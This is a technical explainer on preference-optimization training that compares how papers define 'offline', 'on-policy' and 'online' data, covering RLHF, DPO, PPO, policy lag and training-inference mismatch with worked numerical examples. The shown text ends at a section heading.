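# What "online", "on-policy" and "iterative" mean in preference-optimization papers

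## How preference training gets its responses, labels and updates

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training, when the model can already answer questions and follow instructions. The model learns from comparisons in which one answer to a prompt is labeled better than another. Papers classify preference-optimization methods using the terms "online", "on-policy" and "iterative", but they disagree on what these terms mean.

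Papers use different names for nearly the same procedure. A model that has finished its supervised training writes several responses to each prompt, all before preference training starts. A second model scores the responses and picks a good and a bad one for each prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method whose loss function appears below, then trains the first model on these fixed pairs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, call this offline DPO. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) uses the word "on-policy" for nearly the same procedure, with two responses per prompt and a ranking model named PairRM as the judge. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses both words, describing a batch of on-policy data that researchers generate "offline" before DPO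 starts. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, drew 25 responses per prompt from the starting model and kept the top and bottom of a reward model's ranking. They call the result online DPO.

The same run can correctly be called "offline", "on-policy" and "online" because the terms describe different things. "Offline" here refers to when the data were created, "on-policy" to what generated them, and "online", as Swamy and colleagues use it, to feedback from a reward model instead of the original comparisons.

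### Four steps, and who performs them

Any preference training run has four steps. Researchers choose prompts, something writes responses to them, something labels the responses, and an optimizer changes the parameters of the language model being trained, called the policy. Only the last step has to involve the policy.

Prompts usually come from a public dataset. Lanchantin and colleagues took 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of a million user interactions with ChatGPT. For a second set of experiments, they used math problems from the NuminaMath dataset.

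The behaviour policy is the model or person that wrote the responses. It may be the policy being trained, an older copy of it, another company's model or a human writer.

The label source decides which response is better. It may be a person, a reward model (a network that gives each response a score), a general language model instructed to act as a judge, or an automatic checker. Lanchantin and colleagues used two of these. On WildChat, a reward model scored the responses, and the highest and lowest scorers became a preference pair. On the mathematics problems, a program compared each final answer with the known solution, and a random correct response was paired with a random incorrect one. If the responses to a problem were all correct or all incorrect, the problem was left out of that training step, so the choice of prompts can also depend on the source of the responses.

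To update the policy, training code computes a loss on the labelled responses and takes a gradient step. Most such losses penalize the policy for diverging from a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the starting model.

### The original pipeline: RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes through the middle steps twice, which causes much of the later confusion. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the pipeline in three phases.

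It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pre-trained model imitates good demonstrations. The SFT model then writes two answers to each prompt, and human labellers choose between them. A reward model $r$ learns to predict their choices, under an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

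Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$. This probability is 50% when the answers have equal scores and about 73% when $y_1$ scores one point higher.

In the third phase the labellers have gone home. The policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes new responses, and the reward model scores them. The aim is to find the policy $\pi_\theta$ that maximizes

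$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty, of strength $\beta$, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The subscript $y \sim \pi_\theta$ matters for terminology because it specifies that the policy generates the responses.

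The usual optimizer for this objective is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that another network, the critic, estimates what score to expect. PPO makes tokens more likely when the outcome is better than the critic's estimate. Because generation is slow, PPO often makes several updates on one batch. After the first update, the policy differs slightly from the model that wrote the batch. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to that under the policy that wrote the batch. It clips this ratio to limit how far the batch can move the policy.

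An RLHF run uses two sets of data, so whether its data are "online" depends on which set is meant. The SFT model generates the responses for the human comparisons, and people label them before reinforcement learning begins. The policy generates the later responses during training, and a frozen reward model scores them. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) therefore lists the preference data and the policy training prompts as separate ingredients.

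### The DPO loss and its silence about sources

DPO drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above, whose exact solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so it is very expensive to estimate. But the equation also gives the reward in terms of the policy:

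$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

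- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$; $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same for the reference model.
- $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio of these two probabilities, positive when the policy finds $y$ likelier than the reference model does.
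- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the reference model holds the policy back.
- $\sigma$ is the function defined earlier, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the policy's log-probability for the preferred response by 2 and lowered it for the rejected one by 1. The term inside $\sigma$ is then 0.3, and the loss has dropped to about 0.55. Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

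For each pair, the computation needs four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under each of the two models. The code for the loss in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* takes exactly these four inputs. They don't include who wrote the responses or when anyone labelled them. The RLHF objective averages over responses from $\pi_\theta$, whereas DPO averages over $\mathcal{D}$, which can be any list of pairs.

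Rafailov and colleagues describe two ways to get the preference dataset for DPO. In the first, the reference model writes two responses per prompt and people label them, which gives an "offline dataset". In practice, they say, one would rather reuse public datasets. If the SFT model that produced the responses in such a dataset is unavailable, they first train a reference model on the preferred responses, to bring it closer to that SFT model. Later descriptions of DPO differ in which source of responses they assume. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) calls DPO offline because it uses fixed samples from the reference model. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) gives DPO as its example of off-policy training because the responses usually come from a collection of other models. Under the definition in *SIMPLEMIX*, samples from the SFT model would have counted as on-policy.

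The DPO loss also works on responses that the current policy has just generated. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generate two responses from the current policy at every training step, use a language-model judge to pick the better one, and apply the DPO loss to the resulting preference pair. Lanchantin and colleagues introduce DPO as "an offline alignment algorithm", which describes its original use, but they also run it online in their own experiments.

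The formula accepts any pairs, but a policy does not learn equally well from all of them. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the error of any method that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, assuming preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound grows with a coverage term, which is large when the model that wrote the responses rarely explores the differences that matter for the target policy. Changing the model that writes the responses therefore changes the bound, even if the loss stays the same.

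### Two distinctions from reinforcement learning

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning and predates language models. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, which returns a new state and a reward after each action. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) is a tutorial that takes its basic definitions from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto.

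In Sutton and Barto's terms, learning is on-policy if the policy being improved is also the one that chose the actions in the data, and off-policy if the two differ. *Optimistic Natural Policy Gradient* (2023) gives a strict definition of on-policy, in which the data must come exactly from executing the current policy. Under that definition, PPO is on-policy only for the first update on each batch, although the literature classifies it as an on-policy method.

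An online agent keeps gathering experience from its environment as it learns. In offline learning, as Levine and colleagues define it, the agent trains on a fixed dataset that some behaviour policy, possibly an unknown one, collected once. The agent has no contact with the environment until training is over.

The two distinctions are independent, so an agent can learn both online and off-policy. For example, an agent learning to balance a pendulum might act for 1,000 steps, store them in a memory (the replay buffer), update its policy on a random sample from that memory, and then act again. After ten such cycles the buffer holds 10,000 steps, of which the latest policy took 1,000. About nine tenths of a typical training sample therefore come from earlier policies, which makes the learning off-policy. It is also online, because the agent collects new data from the pendulum in every cycle.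 *Batch Reinforcement Learning with a Nonparametric Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2020) likewise counts DDPG, TD3 and SAC, three well-known algorithms with replay buffers, as "online", and remarks that a method confined to fixed data is at a disadvantage against them.

Even in reinforcement learning, usage was not entirely consistent. The opening illustration in the tutorial by Levine and colleagues uses "online" only for an agent that learns from the current policy's own data, and labels the replay-buffer agent "off-policy". Their argument, however, depends on separating which policy produced the data from whether the agent can collect more. They note that many algorithms that tolerate off-policy data fail when the data are entirely offline. An agent that overestimates an action's value can normally correct the error by trying the action, but it cannot do this with a fixed dataset.

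### What happens to the distinctions when the environment is a reader

Text generation has almost no unknown dynamics for the agent to discover, unlike a task such as controlling a pendulum. Swamy and colleagues formulate it as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token. Kim and colleagues simplify further by treating a whole response as one action, after which an oracle compares two responses. In both formulations, the only outside input is a judgement of the text.

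The pendulum agent receives its reward along with the next state, whereas a judge can label a language model's responses a month after the model writes them. A second judge can relabel the same responses later. Swamy and colleagues describe one of their own "online" runs as amounting to a relabelling of the starting model's samples, with their reward model in place of GPT-4o. The phrase "collected the data during training" could therefore refer to the responses, the labels or both.

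The judge is often a model trained on an earlier batch of human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues stress that its labels cannot add information about human preferences beyond what that batch contained. Papers define contact with an environment differently, so they differ on whether querying a frozen reward model counts.

One training loop often does both the sampling and the scoring, and one word ends up covering both. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* uses "online" for scoring responses that the policy itself produces during training, so the word describes who produced the responses as much as access to the scorer. Guo and colleagues separate the two more carefully. In their method, sampling from the current policy makes the learning on-policy, and asking the judge makes it online. Yet they also write that reinforcement-learning methods are on-policy because they are online, which the replay-buffer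 agent contradicts, since it is online but not on-policy. Kim and colleagues admit in a footnote that the methods they call online are, strictly speaking, only partially so, because the data arrive in batches and may include off-policy responses.

Three plain questions avoid the trouble:

1. Who wrote the responses?
2. When did the labels come into being, and what produced them?
3. How often does the run refresh the responses and the labels?

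*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, makes part of this separation by treating the supervision signal and the "trajectory provenance", or origin of the responses, as different properties of a method. Timing needs separate questions, because the same source of responses and the same judge can supply data once or at every step.

| Training run | Author of the responses | Time and source of the labels | Refresh |
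|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example | The policy, before training | Before training; a reward model | Never |
| DPO on a public dataset | Usually other models | Before training; people or a model | Never |
| RLHF with PPO, third phase | The policy, at most a few updates earlier | During training; a frozen reward model | Every update or every few updates |
| Guo and colleagues | The current policy | During training; a language-model judge | Every update |

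Researchers who call the opening example offline, on-policy or online could all agree on every entry in its row.

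## On-policy: which model wrote the responses

In the opening example, the model wrote its own training responses before preference training began. Papers differ on whether to call such responses on-policy, because every update changes the model's parameters. By the last batch, the policy is no longer the same model that wrote the responses.

### The strict definition

Guo and colleagues define the term for one update at a time. Let $\theta_t$ be the policy's parameters at step $t$, and let the batch for that step contain preference pairs $(y_i^+, y_i^-)$, where $y_i^+$ is the preferred response to prompt $x_i$. The update is on-policy if

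$$(y_i^+, y_i^-) \sim \pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid x_i) \quad \text{for every pair } i$$

and off-policy otherwise. Both responses have to come from the policy as it stands at that step. If another model wrote one of the two, the update is off-policy. It is also off-policy if the policy wrote both of them ten updates earlier. A run is strictly on-policy if every update meets the condition.

The on-policy condition applies to the two responses as the policy wrote them, before the label source chose which one is $y^+$. The preferred responses alone don't follow the policy's distribution, because the label source selected them.

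If the starting model writes all the responses in advance and nobody replaces them (starting-checkpoint data), only the first update is on-policy. That update changes the parameters from $\theta_0$, so every later one is off-policy. Guo and colleagues draw this conclusion, as do Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) in their survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, which classifies data sampled from $\pi_{\theta_0}$ as off-policy for every $t > 0$. Guo and colleagues trained for up to 12,000 steps, and a run of that length on starting-checkpoint data would be on-policy only for the first step.

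Under this definition, "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe the source of the data, not the algorithm. Gao and colleagues use the terms this way and decline to classify PPO or DPO as either. *Large Language Model Post-Training* likewise counts human demonstrations, other models' output, and replayed responses from earlier policies as off-policy.

Guo and colleagues are less strict when they classify other people's methods. Their comparison table lists RSO as having on-policy generation. RSO uses a reward model to reject samples so that the remaining ones approximate draws from the optimal policy. That policy is the intended result of training, so its responses don't come from $\pi_{\theta_t}$.

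### Two ways for the data to drift from the policy

Guo and colleagues separate two causes of mismatch between the training responses and the policy, either of which can occur without the other. An initial shift occurs when the behaviour policy $\rho$, which wrote the responses, is a different model from the starting policy $\pi_{\theta_0}$. A gradual shift occurs as the current policy $\pi_{\theta_t}$ moves away from $\pi_{\theta_0}$ during training.

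DPO on a public dataset usually has both an initial shift and a gradual one. The preliminary fine-tuning that Rafailov and colleagues use reduces the initial shift but not the gradual one. Responses sampled from the starting checkpoint have no initial shift, but the gradual shift appears with the first update and usually grows as training continues.

To check that the mismatch is real, Guo and colleagues took GPT-2 Large as the policy, used a preference dataset of its own responses, and had PaLM 2 S respond to the same prompts. GPT-2 Large gave clearly lower log-probabilities to the PaLM 2 S responses than to either the preferred or the rejected responses of its own. Differences in length could account for part of the gap, because the total log-probability of a text falls as the text gets longer, and Guo and colleagues don't give the lengths. The experiment tests only the initial shift and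 not the gradual one, because GPT-2 Large received no training between the two measurements.

### The loose sense

Many papers call responses on-policy if the policy's starting checkpoint wrote them. This loose sense requires only that the responses match the policy's distribution when training begins. The strict sense also requires them to match it as the policy changes during training.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use "on-policy" in nearly the loose sense, but they qualify it. SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. In one set of experiments, Meng and colleagues started from public instruction-tuned models, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The starting model wrote five new responses to each prompt from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and PairRM picked the best and the worst. This was done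 in a single pass, so the responses never changed during training. Meng and colleagues say they did this to reduce the distribution shift between the starting model and the preference data, and that it brings the setup "closer to an *on-policy* setting". They call the training method itself offline. Both descriptions are also accurate under the strict definition, since the procedure removes the initial shift but not the shift that develops as the model trains.

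*Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open language models, uses "on-policy" more loosely, for text from the SFT model that preference training will start from. The first version of the preference dataset had 96,911 off-policy pairs, with responses from a pool of other models, and 19,444 on-policy pairs. For one experiment, the Tülu team built a mix that they call "strictly on-policy", meaning that every pair includes a response from the SFT model. The other response came from a different model, so under the definition from Guo and colleagues, such a pair is off-policy even at the first update.

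Other researchers use the same kind of data and don't call it on-policy. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research questions by searching the web. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model attempted each task several times, and a language-model evaluator scored the attempts. Zhou and colleagues paired each of the top two attempts with each of the bottom two, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. They then ran DPO with the SFT model as the frozen reference. The policy's starting checkpoint wrote both responses in every pair, so the data meet the loose definition more fully than the Tülu mix does, but Zhou and colleagues describe the training as entirely offline.

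Zhou and colleagues had a practical reason to choose that word. In a trial of online reinforcement learning, 50 training steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They cared most that the model didn't have to search the web during training. To find out which model wrote the trajectories, a reader has to check the description of how they built the pairs.

### A worked example with two responses

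Suppose a policy can produce only two responses to a prompt, A and B, each with probability 0.5 at first. Labellers prefer A. After some training, the policy produces A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2.

The importance ratio of a response is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it:

$$\rho(A) = \frac{0.8}{0.5} = 1.6, \qquad \rho(B) = \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.4$$

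The starting-checkpoint data still contain A and B in equal numbers, but the current policy writes A more often than B. Weighting by the ratios corrects for this. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the unweighted average is 0.5. The weighted average is $0.5 \times 1.6 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0 = 0.8$, which is the current policy's true average. The weights can only correct the frequency of responses that are in the data, so they couldn't account for a third response, C, if the current policy had learned to write it but the starting model never did.

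The preference pairs change as well. A method like DPO learns nothing from comparing A with A, so it needs one of each. The chance that two independent draws give one A and one B was

$$2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.50$$

at the start, and it is now

$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

Out of 100 prompts like this one, the starting model yields about 50 usable pairs and the current policy about 32. In a strictly on-policy run, the A/B comparison therefore becomes rarer as the policy learns to prefer A, while in a run on data from the starting checkpoint it appears at the original rate throughout. The standard DPO loss doesn't correct for this, since its ratios compare the policy with the reference model.

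Real responses have hundreds of tokens, and a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the current policy gives each token a probability only 1% higher than the old policy did, a 500-token response has a ratio of about 145.

### Updates that run ahead of generation

A run can be more or less off-policy, depending on how many updates separate the policy from the model that wrote its data. This number is the policy lag. It can be one or ten thousand, and it is zero throughout a strictly on-policy run.

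PPO usually breaks the strict condition only slightly. If it makes four updates on each batch, the policy lag is 0 at the first update and grows by one with each update, reaching 3 at the fourth.

The lag is often longer in asynchronous training. Large training systems use one program, the inference engine, to write responses and another, the trainer, to compute gradients. Waiting for long responses to finish wastes time, so the trainer keeps updating the model while the inference engine is still writing with older parameters. As *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) points out, the engine can be several gradient steps behind. How far behind depends mainly on how often the system copies the new parameters to the engine (the synchronization interval).

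Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) measured the effect of such a delay in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with a reward of +1 or −1 for each answer. One configuration refreshed the inference engine every 64 steps, but the runs lasted 40, so the starting checkpoint wrote every response in that configuration, and all of its data were on-policy in the loose sense.

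Before training, the smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 8.2% of the test problems. Training with an up-to-date engine raised this to 46.5%. With the stale engine and no correction, accuracy fell to 0.2%. With the best standard correction, which weights each token by its importance ratio and removes a systematic bias in the gradient, accuracy reached 32.0%.

PPO did no better than the uncorrected method, and its accuracy fell to zero. Li and colleagues trace this to the denominator of the clipped ratio. In their PPO runs, the denominator used the trainer's parameters from just before each batch, which were already many updates ahead of the engine that wrote the responses. The clip therefore limited how far the policy moved within a batch but did not correct for the gap that already existed between the trainer and the engine.

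The Countdown runs show that two datasets can both be on-policy in the loose sense, or both come from "the model itself", and still have very different effects on the same algorithm. They don't show that starting-checkpoint data ruin preference training, because they used policy gradients, a high learning rate and one narrow task. DPO has a different loss and a reference model that limits how far the policy moves, and the OffSeeker model improved on all six of its benchmarks after DPO on starting-checkpoint data.

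### Temperature and truncation

A response can come from the current parameters and still not come from the current policy's distribution. The sampling temperature $\tau$ is a setting that sharpens or flattens the choice among tokens. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/\tau}}$$

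Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose that A and B are single tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.8, which Meng and colleagues used, the sampler picks A 85% of the time instead of 80%, and the chance of drawing a pair with one of each drops from 0.32 to about 0.26. Guo and colleagues sampled at 0.9 in their experiments, so their method doesn't quite satisfy their definition unless the temperature counts as part of the policy. It's possible to read the definition that way, but then the loss has to compute its probabilities at the same temperature.

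Some researchers move away from the policy's distribution on purpose. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Property-Driven Protein Inverse Folding with Multi-Objective Preference Alignment*, use DPO to train a model that designs protein sequences. They generate training data at a higher temperature than they use for evaluation, to get more varied sequences to compare.

Truncation has a harsher effect. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least $p$, and discards the rest. With $p$ set to 0.75, the example policy can only write A, so it never produces a mixed pair, and importance weighting can't correct for the absence of B. Gao and colleagues nevertheless list top-p sampling among the methods for collecting on-policy data, along with beam search, which looks for high-probability responses instead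 of drawing at random from the policy. They strictly limit how old the parameters can be but allow a range of decoding methods.

Truncation also makes the mismatch harder to measure. Li and colleagues warn that an inference engine may report log-probabilities from a different distribution than the one it sampled the token from, which would make any importance ratio computed from them wrong. In their own experiments, they sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation, so their measurements don't include this effect.

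### One set of parameters, two programs

A system that waits for every response, makes one update per batch and samples at a temperature of 1 can still fail the strict definition. The inference engine and the trainer run the same model with different low-level code, group the computations differently and may store numbers at different precision, so rounding errors give the same token slightly different probabilities in the two programs. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) therefore describes even a fully synchronous on-policy system as producing slightly off-policy data.

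The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network, called experts. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each expert is either used or skipped, so a tiny rounding error can send a token through different experts.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two programs give to the same tokens. The difference is small on average and for most tokens, but it reaches 1.0 for a few, which means that one program gives the token a probability close to 1 and the other gives it a probability close to 0.

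Researchers usually summarize the gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence per token. If $q$ is the distribution from which the engine samples and $p_\theta$ is the trainer's distribution for the current policy, this is the average of

$$\log q(y_t \mid h_t) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$$

over the tokens that the engine writes, where $h_t$ is the text before token $y_t$. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. In the worked example, the divergence between the old policy and the new one is 0.22 nats.

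*How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) applies this measure to distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's assessment of the student's own responses. The mismatch was 0.0008 nats per token with vLLM, a widely used inference engine, in the ordinary 16-bit format BF16. Li and colleagues also found a numerical gap below 0.001 in BF16. When they ran the engine in an 8-bit format to save memory and time, the gap rose to about 0.02.

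Small gaps per token add up over a response. In the 8-bit runs, the total on long responses was 8.9 nats, so the two programs' probabilities for the same text differed by a factor of about 7,000. Without correction, the 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 26.4% accuracy, compared with 46.5% for on-policy training. Removing the systematic bias in the gradient raised accuracy to 46.5%.

Stale parameters and rounding errors both change the probability of a token, but Li and colleagues can separate their effects exactly. They have the trainer compute one more log-probability, using the old parameters $\theta_{\text{old}}$ that the engine had when it wrote the response:

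$$\log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}{q(y_t \mid h_t)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid h_t)}}_{\text{effect of the updates}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid h_t)}{q(y_t \mid h_t)}}_{\text{effect of the software}}$$

Suppose the engine gave a token a probability of 0.50, the trainer would have given it 0.51 with the same parameters, and the current policy gives it 0.80. The effect of the updates is $\log(0.80/0.51)$, or 0.45, and the effect of the software is $\log(0.51/0.50)$, or 0.02. (Li and colleagues call the first term the policy lag, although they measure it in log-probability and not in update steps.)

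The software term stayed about the same throughout training, while the update term grew by two orders of magnitude.

| Difference between the engine and the current policy | Nats per token | Over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BF16 engine, *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* | 0.0008 | Average over 200 steps |
| 8-bit engine, Li and colleagues | About 0.02 | Roughly constant |
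| Starting-checkpoint parameters, Li and colleagues | 0.15 at step 11 | Grows |

The last figure, for their larger model with 1.7 billion parameters, is nearly 200 times the first, but the comparison is rough because the models and learning rates differ. None of the measurements come from DPO, which is probably less exposed to the software gap because the trainer computes all four log-probabilities in its loss. The engine affects only which responses enter the data. When DPO trains on fixed responses written by the starting checkpoint, the hundreds or thousands of updates to the model since then are likely to matter far more than rounding.

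### If almost no system qualifies

Taken literally, the strict definition excludes nearly every real training run. Even the runs that Li and colleagues use as their on-policy standard have the small BF16 gap. One could argue that this makes the strict definition useless, and that the loose sense is better because it at least sorts real datasets into two groups.

The loose sense of "on-policy" groups together runs with very different policy lags. In a run of 500 updates on responses from the starting checkpoint, the lag rises from 0 to 499. In a PPO run with four updates per batch, it never exceeds 3. Both runs are on-policy in the loose sense. The loose sense does capture the fact that there was no initial shift, but a paper can convey that by saying that the starting checkpoint wrote the responses.

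The strict definition is useful as the zero point of a scale, because researchers can report how far their run is from it instead of claiming to meet it exactly. Policy lag is the easiest measure, since it only requires counting updates, but a large update moves the policy further than a small one. Li and colleagues found that runs at half the learning rate followed the same curve as the originals once they plotted progress against the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. A lag of 20 updates is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the learning rate.

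Divergence measures the distance directly, and it covers stale parameters and software differences together. Its weakness is that it is an average, which can look harmless while a few tokens go badly wrong. Li and colleagues therefore also track the effective sample size, the share of the data that still carries weight after importance weighting:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_q[\rho^2]}$$

In the worked example, the effective sample size is $1/(0.5 \times 1.6^2 + 0.5 \times 0.4^2)$, or 0.74, so 100 old responses are worth about 74 new ones. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell below one half at step 11. With a smooth, bell-shaped distribution of log-ratios, this would have happened three steps later. Importance weighting also began to fail at step 11, and by step 30 the model had diverged from on-policy training 152 times as much as two separate on-policy runs diverged from each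 other. Li and colleagues also saw runs collapse with no warning sign in the divergence measured on the engine's own text.

Good benchmark scores don't replace these numbers. Gholipour et al. point out that preserved quality shows only that a method works in the setting its developers tested. The gradient estimate may still be wrong, so a run with longer responses or a higher learning rate could fail.

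All three measures have limits when neither the policy nor an earlier version of it wrote the data. Policy lag is undefined for a response from another company's model, because that model was never an earlier version of the policy. The divergence and the effective sample size require the writer's token probabilities, which the builders of public datasets rarely record and human writers don't have. The remaining option is to compare how probable the responses are under the policy with how probable the policy's own responses are, as Guo and colleagues did with GPT-2 Large.

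## Online: whether new labels can be obtained during training

A new response from the policy has no label, so something has to judge it before the optimizer can learn from it. Many papers call training "online" if it can obtain such labels as it runs. Others use the word for the sampling of new responses itself, or only when people provide the new labels.

Under all of these uses, DPO on a public dataset is offline, and a run in which people keep comparing the policy's newest responses is online. The uses differ on many cases in between, including standard RLHF. The term "fresh labels", meaning labels that arrive during training for responses that had none before, helps describe those cases without choosing among the uses.

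### Current responses, labelled on the fly

Guo and colleagues define "online" formally in an appendix. An update at step $t$ is online if

$$(y_i^1, y_i^2) \sim \pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid x_i) \quad \text{and} \quad (y_i^+, y_i^-) = f(x_i, y_i^1, y_i^2)$$

The function $f$ takes two responses to prompt $x_i$ and labels one as preferred and the other as rejected. For learning to be online, $f$ has to be accessible during training. It may be a group of human labellers, a reward model or a language model. Learning is offline if the responses were written before training began, potentially by a different policy. The paper calls the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF "consistently online" because the policy writes each response during training and the reward model is always available to score it.

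The condition on $y_i^1$ and $y_i^2$ is the strict definition of on-policy, so every online update is also on-policy. But Guo and colleagues then say that online training could technically be off-policy, for instance by using both online and offline data, although few people do this. This contradicts their own definition, because an update on off-policy responses fails the first condition and so can't be online.

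The remark makes sense if "online" describes a whole run in which only some updates meet the definition, or if it means only that $f$ is available. The main text of the paper supports the second reading, since there the method is online because of the judge.

The definitions also don't cover every case. If a labeller compares two responses that the policy wrote 50 updates ago, an update on that pair is neither online, because the responses aren't current, nor offline, because the policy wrote them during training. Asynchronous systems can produce such pairs routinely.

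New labels and on-policy responses usually occur together, so the conflict is easy to overlook. A response that the policy has just written has no stored label unless it repeats an earlier response word for word, so strictly on-policy training needs new labels. However, a labeller can judge an old response as easily as a new one, so training can use new labels without being on-policy.

### Access to a preference oracle

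Gao and colleagues call training online if it can get labels while it runs from the "preference oracle", an idealized source of true preferences, or from something that approximates it. They call training offline if feedback isn't available in real time.

They cite Guo and Xiong (2024), whose *Alignment Guidebook*, a long blog post, has an almost identical definition. Guo and Xiong write the oracle as

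$$\mathcal{P}(x, a^1, a^2) = P(a^1 \succ a^2 \mid x)$$

which is the probability that response $a^1$ beats response $a^2$ for prompt $x$. Each query returns one random verdict with this probability. If the probability is 0.7, ten queries about the same pair favour $a^1$ seven times on average, and every verdict adds a little evidence about the true value. A frozen reward model, one that nobody updates during policy training, behaves differently. It returns the same two scores however often the training code asks.

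This definition doesn't restrict where the responses come from. A run that sends old, stored responses to human labellers has oracle access, so it qualifies. Gao and colleagues accept that online feedback can be combined with off-policy data, though they call this rare. But they explain the definition as feedback on responses "sampled from the current actor model", and their pseudocode always samples from the policy in the online setting. They thus implicitly apply the condition on responses that Guo and colleagues imposed explicitly.

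Taken literally, "can be queried" is too weak a test for whether a run is online. Almost any team could call a commercial language model as a judge halfway through a DPO run on a public dataset, but nobody would call the run online because of that option. It is more useful to ask whether the run does query the oracle. Gao and colleagues come close to saying so when they write that the setting depends only on whether the preference signal is generated in real time or stored in advance.

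The word "approximator" causes more trouble, because neither document specifies how good the approximation has to be. A frozen reward model approximates human preference, sometimes badly, so PPO with a frozen reward model is online if the definition is read literally. Gao and colleagues classify it that way, but Guo and Xiong classify it as offline.

### New human comparisons on successive models

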